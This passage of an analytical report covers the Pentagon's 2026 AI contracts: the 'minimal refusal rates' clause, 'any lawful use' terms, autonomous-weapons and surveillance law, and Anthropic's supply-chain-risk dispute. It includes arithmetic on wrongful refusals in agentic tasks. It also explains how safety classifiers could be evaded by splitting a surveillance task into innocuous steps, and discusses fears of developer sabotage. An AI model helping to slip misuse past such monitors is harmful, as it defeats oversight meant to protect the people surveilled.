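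The Pentagon could reduce this problem by having developers make specific forecasts, which are much easier to score than vague warnings, and comparing the forecasts with what happens. Before a release, a developer might predict how often a model will invent a source when it summarises a long report. Independent testers could then measure the rate, and a company that regularly exaggerated or played down its risks would get a poor track record.

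But this takes testers, and in 2025 the Pentagon halved the office that oversees operational testing. Khlaaf called the cut a sign of faster adoption without the checks in place since the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*. She added that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the schedules of the four contracts allowed. The Pentagon was asking suppliers for more advice at about the time it lost much of its ability to check that advice.

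### The amendment labelled P00003

In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated amendments to extend the prototype work. The disputed document, labelled P00003, is a version of one of these amendments to OpenAI's agreement. It requires OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines mission models as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

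The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives the following sequence of events:

1. On 6 February 2026 OpenAI and the government signed a separate document agreeing to the contents of an expanded P00003.
2. The Intercept later requested only final, signed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The Pentagon released the version with the refusal wording, and none of the released papers carried a mark identifying it as a draft.
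3. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this version was the signed one.
4. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
5. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael's office, suggested that it might be a draft but was not sure what it was. He promised an explanation and then stopped replying.
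6. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Neither side gave The Intercept the final text, and no corrected version appears to have come out since.

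Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for models with minimal refusal rates. OpenAI confirmed the request when it denied accepting it, but whether the company accepted is disputed.

The signature of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer are evidence that it did. But the signature shows only that the two sides agreed on some version of P00003, and a lawyer who relied on a client's files could have repeated the client's mistake. OpenAI's denial is specific enough that a single released page could disprove it, so a false denial would be a considerable risk for the company. The Pentagon's statement is less useful because it covers only "active" contracts, and a clause could have applied for three weeks in February before the next amendment removed it. OpenAI's account is more likely to be right, but the two parties have not proved it, although they could easily do so.

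The next amendment, signed on 27 February, has the same heading on mission models, but officials blacked out all the text under it. Even if OpenAI removed the phrase, readers cannot see what replaced it.

### Why would a military want fewer refusals?

Developers train commercial models to decline many requests about weapons and violence, which are ordinary subjects in military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. Similar training could stop a model from translating a message about a bomb or summarising a report on nerve gas, even though an analyst has a lawful and sometimes urgent reason to ask. Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech, quoted on LexBlog, that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

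Refusals are more troublesome when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can stop a long task. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of steps, and the risk at each step is independent, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. A commander planning to depend on such an agent would reasonably want a very low rate.

Anthropic accepted part of this argument when it trained Claude Gov to refuse less than commercial Claude, so a mission model with fewer refusals is not unusual in itself. It matters which refusals the developer removes, and an overall refusal rate does not show that.

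Take a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, of which 9,990 are lawful and ten are plainly unlawful:

| Model | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with ordinary commercial training | 200 | 10 | 2.1% |
| B, adapted with care | 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| C, adapted badly | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| D, with no refusals at all | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Models B and C have the same refusal rate, although B refuses exactly the requests it should and C refuses only those it should accept. A developer told to minimise that rate would have to supply D, which refuses nothing. A better contract would set a low target refusal rate for authorised work and a high one for plainly unlawful requests.

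Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. That is a natural reading, but the paperwork does not describe the requests the Pentagon had in mind, so something like model B is also possible. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that OpenAI has said it is not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. If true, this rules out the most extreme reading, but a model with safety training can still refuse very little.

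### What could be lost with the refusals?

Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026) argues that reducing a model's refusals moves decisions from the developer's policy staff to the military's chain of command. Defenders of the Pentagon would call that an advantage, because officers answer for their orders, have lawyers to advise them, and have information that a model lacks. A model has only the text it is given, so it usually cannot tell an authorised operation from a crime.

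Those arguments are weaker when the chain of command fails, which is when refusals matter most. An official might use an intelligence tool to track a former partner, or a commander might give a clearly illegal order, which soldiers have a duty to refuse. If a model does work that once took 20 analysts, fewer people are in a position to object, and a model that never refuses won't object in their place. A refusal can also make an honest user recheck a request that they had worded badly or not thought through.

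OpenAI says its contracts forbid certain uses, such as mass domestic surveillance. But a contract cannot block a forbidden request when a user submits it, as a model trained to refuse can.

Khlaaf also objects to companies setting the limits, because decisions about targets and safeguards in war are the duty of states. Both this objection and the one to models without safeguards can be met if the state writes the rules for refusals, publishes as much of them as it safely can, and has independent testers check the model against them. The Pentagon would then get a model that does lawful work reliably, and the developer would no longer decide what a soldier may ask.

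The contract's wording may matter less than the dispute suggests. Direct Message News points out that developers can adjust refusal rates fairly easily, so OpenAI could build a model that rarely refuses even if no clause requires it. Testing the military model and the consumer version on the same requests would resolve more of the dispute than reading the missing page of P00003.

### What is behind the redactions?

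Amendments to the agreements expanded the scope of the work, and officials have hidden the descriptions of what was added, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidential information. Both reasons can be legitimate, since a list of intelligence problems could help an adversary and technical details could help a competitor. It is harder to see why the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment had to be blacked out. As a result, the public doesn't know who monitors the system, what they can see or whether they can stop it.

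The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that those developers have less oversight, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified work, which may contain a comparable section.

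## What does "any lawful use" allow, and which limits have developers kept?

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. His memorandum included no sample wording, but he wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that uses of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general. In May, when the Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks, it described the permitted scope as "lawful operational use".

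A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" clause adds no prohibitions of its own, so the clause allows whatever the law allows. The law allows a great deal in autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, the two areas where developers have most wanted limits.

### What the law requires of autonomous weapons

No US law bans lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. The general law of war still requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties can make a particular attack illegal, for example if the software cannot tell a tank from a school bus, but they do not ban autonomy itself.

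The more specific rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

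This rule does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander might send a swarm of drones to attack tanks within a marked area for two hours. Nobody would look at each tank before a drone hit it, but the commander would have judged the target, the place and the time, and the Pentagon could well consider that appropriate. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

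The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the approval no longer covers them. Frontier models could strain this procedure, because replacing the model in a weapon might count as such a change, and Hegseth wants users to have new versions within 30 days of release.

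Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than rewriting them from scratch. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship is usually not considered autonomous, even if it steers itself, but one that searches an area for any ship of a certain type probably is.

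Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. Bloomberg reviewed an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting manual, which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that faster wars may require fully autonomous systems. The manual also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but does not supply the ethical guidelines it calls for. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The manual and the official may both be right, since the official was describing current AI rather than the future systems the manual anticipates.

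In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version, and no replacement seems to have come out since. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach. The Pentagon can make such a change without Congress because the directive is a policy, not a law.

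### Surveillance law and the gap for bought data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In a criminal case, officials normally need a warrant from a judge to search a home or tap a phone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally also need a warrant to demand a phone company's records of where someone's phone has been over a week or more.

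Separate rules govern foreign intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, agencies generally need an order from a special court to intercept the communications of a person inside the United States. A later amendment lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an order for each target. Agencies also obtain messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, which officials call incidental collection. Executive Order 12333 covers much of the remaining intelligence work and requires each agency to have procedures for handling information about Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce the law at home.

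Most of these rules concern information that officials intercept or force someone to hand over, not information they buy. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations, which data brokers sell to many kinds of customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use such data, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. An agency still needs an authorised purpose and must follow its own procedures, but no judge reviews the purchase.

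Warren says that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. She asked Hegseth whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyse them. NSPM-11 does not rule this out, because it prohibits only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

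### The terms that developers accepted

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement for classified systems late on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. He said the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Many people doubted this. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *All Lawful Use* records speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or even "completely toothless", because Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

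The next day OpenAI published extracts from the agreement and named three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language is narrower than these red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which is not the same as control over each attack, so the clause may forbid very little that Pentagon policy allows.

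The February extracts ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An agency could argue that its procedures are a constraint, and that information on sale to many buyers is not private. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed extra wording that closed much of this gap. It bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and says the Pentagon "understands this limitation" to cover deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data. If buying such data is legal, as agencies believe, the new wording is stricter than the law. But it does not cover data on Americans that an agency gathers while targeting foreigners, and a lawyer could use its opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", to argue for a weaker limit.

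OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but it did not quote a clause to that effect. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

OpenAI says its limits will still apply if the law changes, because the contract refers to current laws and policies. The published text supports this only in part. A sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Once the Pentagon rewrites the directive, the two sides could disagree about which version applies, unless an unpublished part of the contract settles it.

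In July OpenAI issued broader principles, which apply to its existing work with the Pentagon, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles are more candid about weapons than the February announcement. Appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions in advance about the type of target, the area and the duration. The two-hour drone swarm could meet that standard. Systems that automate much of the targeting process need closer scrutiny, but OpenAI does not exclude them.

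OpenAI considers all this consistent with its red lines. But "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" sounds like a complete ban, and journalists still report it as one. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said OpenAI had written bans on autonomous weapons into its Pentagon work.

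The July principles define surveillance more broadly in some respects. For instance, they rule out retaliating against people who exercise their rights, and using inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage someone. But they do not mention bought data, and OpenAI can change them alone, while changing a contract clause requires both parties to agree. The company expects its decisions on individual projects to build up into a kind of "case law", which it has promised to share with its staff.

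The public knows Google's terms only through the press. The Next Web reported that in late April the company agreed to let its AI be used on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding duty. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the contract allows domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight and control.

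On the day Google confirmed the deal, Bloomberg reported that Google had dropped out of a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Declining a project is a more reliable way for a developer to stay out of it than a contract clause restricting use, although another company may take the developer's place.

xAI agreed terms for classified systems in February. Fortune (2026) reports that they are similar to Google's, as are those of OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Warren asked for the full text of all the May agreements, and for an explanation of how xAI's February terms differed from them.

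Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and lost its Pentagon business as a result. Both restrictions clearly go beyond existing law, but they too are somewhat vague. For example, Anthropic and the Pentagon could easily disagree about how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

| Terms | Is the text public? | Weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Do they add to existing law? |
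|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement, 28 February | Extracts | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No "unconstrained" monitoring | Very little |
| OpenAI's addition, 2 March | Extracts | Unchanged | No deliberate tracking, including with bought data | Yes, on bought data |
| OpenAI's principles, 8 July | In full | People must set the target type, area and duration | No unauthorised or unconstrained analysis, and no use of inferred sensitive traits against people | In part, but OpenAI can change them |
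| Google's agreement, April | Press quotations | "Should not" serve autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight | "Should not" serve mass surveillance, perhaps with the same exception | Probably not |
| xAI's agreement, February | No | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly any lawful use |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Described in court rulings | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Yes, on both |

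### One case under every set of terms

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a month of location data on 100,000 phones in an American city. If each phone's position is recorded every 15 minutes, the file has 2,880 entries per phone and 288 million in total. The office asks a model to work out where each owner lives and works, which clinics, churches and protests they visited, and who they probably are.

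An analyst who needed half an hour for each phone would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to cover a city's 100,000 phones, so in practice nobody would do it. If a thousand copies of a model each needed one minute per phone, they would finish in 100 minutes. The model makes the project practical without any change in the data or the law.

Under an "any lawful use" clause with no other limits, the answer depends on the office's own lawyers. The request would probably be allowed if they could find an authorised purpose, such as protecting a nearby base from foreign spies, and follow the procedures for Americans' data. The same would be true under xAI's contract if it contains only the reported clause.

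OpenAI's February wording would probably allow the project too, because the office could call it constrained. The March addition would forbid it, since it deliberately tracks Americans with bought data. An intelligence agency such as the NSA could not run the project under this agreement, but could ask OpenAI for another one.

If OpenAI negotiated that new agreement from its July principles alone, the result would be less certain. An authorised project with some limits might be allowed, at least until somebody used a person's religion or health against them. The principles would also prevent the model from deciding on its own that someone met the legal standard for surveillance, but it could still prepare the profile an official used to make that decision.

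It is unclear whether Google's terms would forbid a government office from profiling 100,000 Americans through their phones. The project looks like domestic mass surveillance, but the office could assign a supervisor and claim to have provided appropriate oversight. Anthropic's restriction would forbid the project. If it covered only 50 phones, Anthropic's restriction might not apply, but OpenAI's March wording still would, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be on a mass scale. On this use, OpenAI therefore obtained a broader written limit than the one Anthropic was defending.

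### Can a developer enforce a limit?

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It says other developers have reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Its published case cites the contract wording, software that checks how people use the model, and a cloud deployment that involves OpenAI's own security-cleared staff. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March. He later apologised for the message's tone.

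Contract wording works best on people who intend to comply. A military lawyer can read the clause before a new project starts and tell the office not to proceed, without the developer knowing. The March addition is useful here because it explicitly mentions purchased data. Vague terms help much less, since each side interprets them in its own favour. Wording also does little against someone willing to conceal a breach. OpenAI says it could end the contract after a violation, but it would first have to discover the violation, and ending the contract would also cut off lawful users.

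Technical safeguards can help with detection. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect ones. A classifier can catch an explicit request to "track these protesters". It would have more trouble with the location file, which is a table of numbers, times and coordinates. The table may not show whether the phones' owners are Americans, who sold the data or whether a court approved the search. The office could also split the work into steps that each have innocent uses, with one request to find where phones spend the night and a later one to match addresses to names.

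Rare misuse is also hard to find among many ordinary requests. If ten out of a million daily requests broke the rules, a classifier that caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate requests would find nine violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would read more than 1,100 flagged requests for each violation they found. If the software blocked flagged requests automatically, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, which commanders would be unlikely to tolerate for long.

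Training the model to refuse certain requests is another safeguard, but there is little public evidence about this for OpenAI's Pentagon models. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) described standards meant to prevent its commercial models from facilitating violence, persecution or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's mission models may follow different standards.

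Enforcing a limit also depends on who controls the safety settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own. If the customer can have a safeguard switched off, it may still prevent accidents, but it cannot enforce a limit on the customer.

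OpenAI's discretion is hard to reconcile with NSPM-11. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that runs and updates a filter on every request appears to have some of that power. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring describe this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum applies more to technical control than to written limits, so it restricts OpenAI's method more than Anthropic's, which gave the company no means of interfering with a deployed model. How the Pentagon and OpenAI have resolved this is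 not public. They may have agreed that the government approves changes to the filter, which would leave OpenAI with less discretion than it advertised.

OpenAI's main argument on weapons is that it keeps its models in the cloud. This makes one important kind of autonomous weapon impractical but leaves others possible. OpenAI does not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field such as those inside a drone, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models on such devices. That is right for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose the targets and send coordinates to drones with much simpler software on board, without a human having to intervene.

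Cloud-only deployment poses no similar obstacle to surveillance, because analysing 288 million records is work suited to a data centre. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it cites cloud-only deployment when explaining why its models cannot power autonomous weapons but does not mention it in the equivalent answer on surveillance.

Cleared staff could notice problems that a classifier misses, since they can ask what a dataset is for. An engineer who has spent months with an office will recognise an odd request sooner than software will. The value of cleared staff depends on how many there are, which projects they can see and whether they can stop a project. OpenAI has published none of these details. Secrecy rules would keep these staff from warning the public, though they could report a violation to their managers or to a government inspector.

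Amodei's phrase fits the February wording on weapons, which barely restricts anything, but it is too harsh for the March wording on surveillance and for the arrangement as a whole. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and relied on its customers' promises and the model's training. OpenAI has at least a chance of detecting a breach, if it has the access it describes.

### Who should set the limits?

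The government's position starts from accountability. NSPM-11 attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A supplier's veto would come from outside that chain. OpenAI partly agrees, stating in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

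There is also a practical argument for using the law as the single standard. The Pentagon now buys from at least eight companies for its classified networks. If each defined surveillance or autonomy differently, an officer would need to know which model a piece of software used before giving it a lawful task. An order that was permitted one day could breach a contract the next because a contractor had switched models. Disputes over vague terms could also arise during an operation, when nobody has time to resolve them.

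On weapons, Anthropic argues that, as the maker, it knows its product is not reliable enough. An aircraft manufacturer can state a maximum load without usurping military command. This is a strong reason for the military to listen, especially as the developer has seen the model fail in ways that a buyer's tests may miss, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent prohibition. In an emergency, a commander may overload the aircraft because the alternative is worse, and is responsible for the result. The Pentagon can also run its own tests and may find a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles at sea, for which a model is good enough.

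More accurate models make surveillance more dangerous, and developers argue that the law has not caught up. Legislators wrote most of the rules when large amounts of purchased data were of little use without many analysts, so they had less reason to restrict it. A developer can decline to sell a service for surveillance and leave the government free to buy from a competitor or do the work itself. Declining does not require the developer to claim a better right than anyone else to decide which laws are out of date, which would be the obvious objection.

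The form of the limit therefore matters, because a company that can stop a lawful operation already under way has a veto over the military, whereas a restriction that both sides sign beforehand is a condition of sale, which the Pentagon can weigh against the product's price and quality before committing. The Pentagon sometimes accepts such conditions. The March wording on bought data seems to prohibit something agencies regard as legal, although officials could answer that they had already ruled the practice out and that the wording merely clarifies this. OpenAI says the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it.

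If both sides are mainly worried about timing, a contract could specify when its limits expire. A restriction on autonomous weapons might lapse once the model reached an agreed error rate in independent tests for a specific task. A restriction on using purchased data might last until Congress passed its own rule, as several bills propose.

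## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and went to court. In February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept an "any lawful use" clause. It refused, so President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August Judge Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one law and blocked the government-wide ban. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, unless the full appeals court changes the result.

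The failed negotiations are unusually well documented because the government had to file its emails with Anthropic in the California case, and people from both sides described the meetings in sworn statements.

### The talks, September 2025 to February 2026

The dispute grew out of a plan to offer Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to Anthropic's later account to the appeals court, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on access for "all lawful uses". The terms would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that it even accepted weapons development. It refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance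 of Americans.

From 4 December 2025 until 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged arguments and draft contract wording by email. Amodei presented the two restrictions as a developer's advice about its product. On 15 January he wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

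That offer is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's later accusation that Anthropic was trying to force the military into submission. But Michael had reason to doubt that the disagreement was only technical. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and better test results would not resolve that objection.

Exceptions to Anthropic's red lines caused further trouble. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one. Anthropic could see its willingness to consider exceptions as flexibility, but to the Pentagon it meant that an officer under attack might have to call a private company. Michael later wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S.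 District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond its usage policy.

The dispute became public in January and February. Newspapers reported both sides' positions, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay and in an interview with The New York Times. The Pentagon also learned that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, apparently the Maduro raid. The court file does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance or the operation's legality or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael has not identified anything the company did to stop it.

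### The ultimatum of 24 February

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials. According to Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not describe Claude as unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

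He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon never tried this against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it did not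 sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that it was ordering a model Anthropic already supplied, and that a supplier cannot use terms of sale to control what soldiers do with the goods.

Using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. A company can be both to some extent, because a military that depends heavily on one supplier is most at risk if that supplier becomes unreliable. The Pentagon had relied on Claude alone for its classified work. But the two threats make little sense together as a response to a fear of sabotage. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its next model, forcing the company to build it would have increased the danger. He more likely wanted Anthropic to sign the clause and used any threat that might work.

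Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in a public statement on 26 February. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, because he considered some uses beyond what current AI can do safely and others a threat to democratic values.

### The orders of 27 February and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

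A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with it. Taken literally, this meant that an airline with a contract to fly soldiers could not use Claude to answer passengers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order the ban on commercial dealings, but he had still not withdrawn it six months later.

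Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The GSA suspended Claude on its shared USAi service, and the government's personnel office blocked access. State Department staff received instructions to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and others followed within days. The government's files contain no record of any agency raising a supply chain concern about Anthropic before that week.

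The written justification followed the announcements. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk on Monday 2 March, one business day after them, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Michael wrote that a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat". In his account, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and asked for an approval role, and again when it used the talks for publicity and questioned a military operation. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. According to Anthropic (2026), it did not receive the determination under the second law until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

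On the morning of 4 March, Michael also sent Amodei updated contract wording. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The email weakens the government's case that a hostile Anthropic might poison the military's software, since an official who believed that would hardly be about to sign a contract with the company. But it also helps the government, because if Michael was still willing to sign after all of Anthropic's public criticism, the contract probably mattered more to him than the criticism did.

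### What was the Pentagon afraid of?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a model could fail in the middle of an operation. Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order. Suppose a unit uses a model to sort radar tracks during a drone attack, and the model refuses because the task looks like autonomous killing. People could die in the minutes it takes the unit to switch to another method. This could happen even if the developer meant no harm, and the effect on the unit would be the same as if the refusal were sabotage.

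The Pentagon cannot look inside a model and has to rely partly on the developer, so trust is a legitimate consideration, and Anthropic had told officials that it objected to some lawful missions. At the hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the three appeals judges seemed to share this concern. Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". On this view, Michael needed to show only a small chance that Anthropic would interfere, because lives depended on the software and other companies were willing to supply it.

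Anthropic answered in its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" and found no malicious code or covert ties to a foreign adversary. Anthropic cannot access a model after handing it over, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Michael said that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Claude software for malicious changes, but the government has never claimed that the audit found any. Officials who still distrusted the company could stop buying from it, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

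The clause the Pentagon demanded would not have stopped a model from refusing in mid-operation, which was the failure the Pentagon feared. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer, while refusals come from training and filters. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, the Claude models on classified networks would have behaved exactly as they had the day before. Signing might have influenced how the company trained later versions, and it would have given the Pentagon a stronger complaint if one of them refused. To protect against a refusal in mid-operation, the Pentagon needed tests, a replacement model on standby, or a contract term about refusals.

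### Two laws, two definitions

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code is the older of the laws that Hegseth used. Congress passed it in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service had broken into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both define a supply chain risk, in similar but not identical words:

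| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect? | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading a system | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating a product's function |
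| What does the law protect? | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
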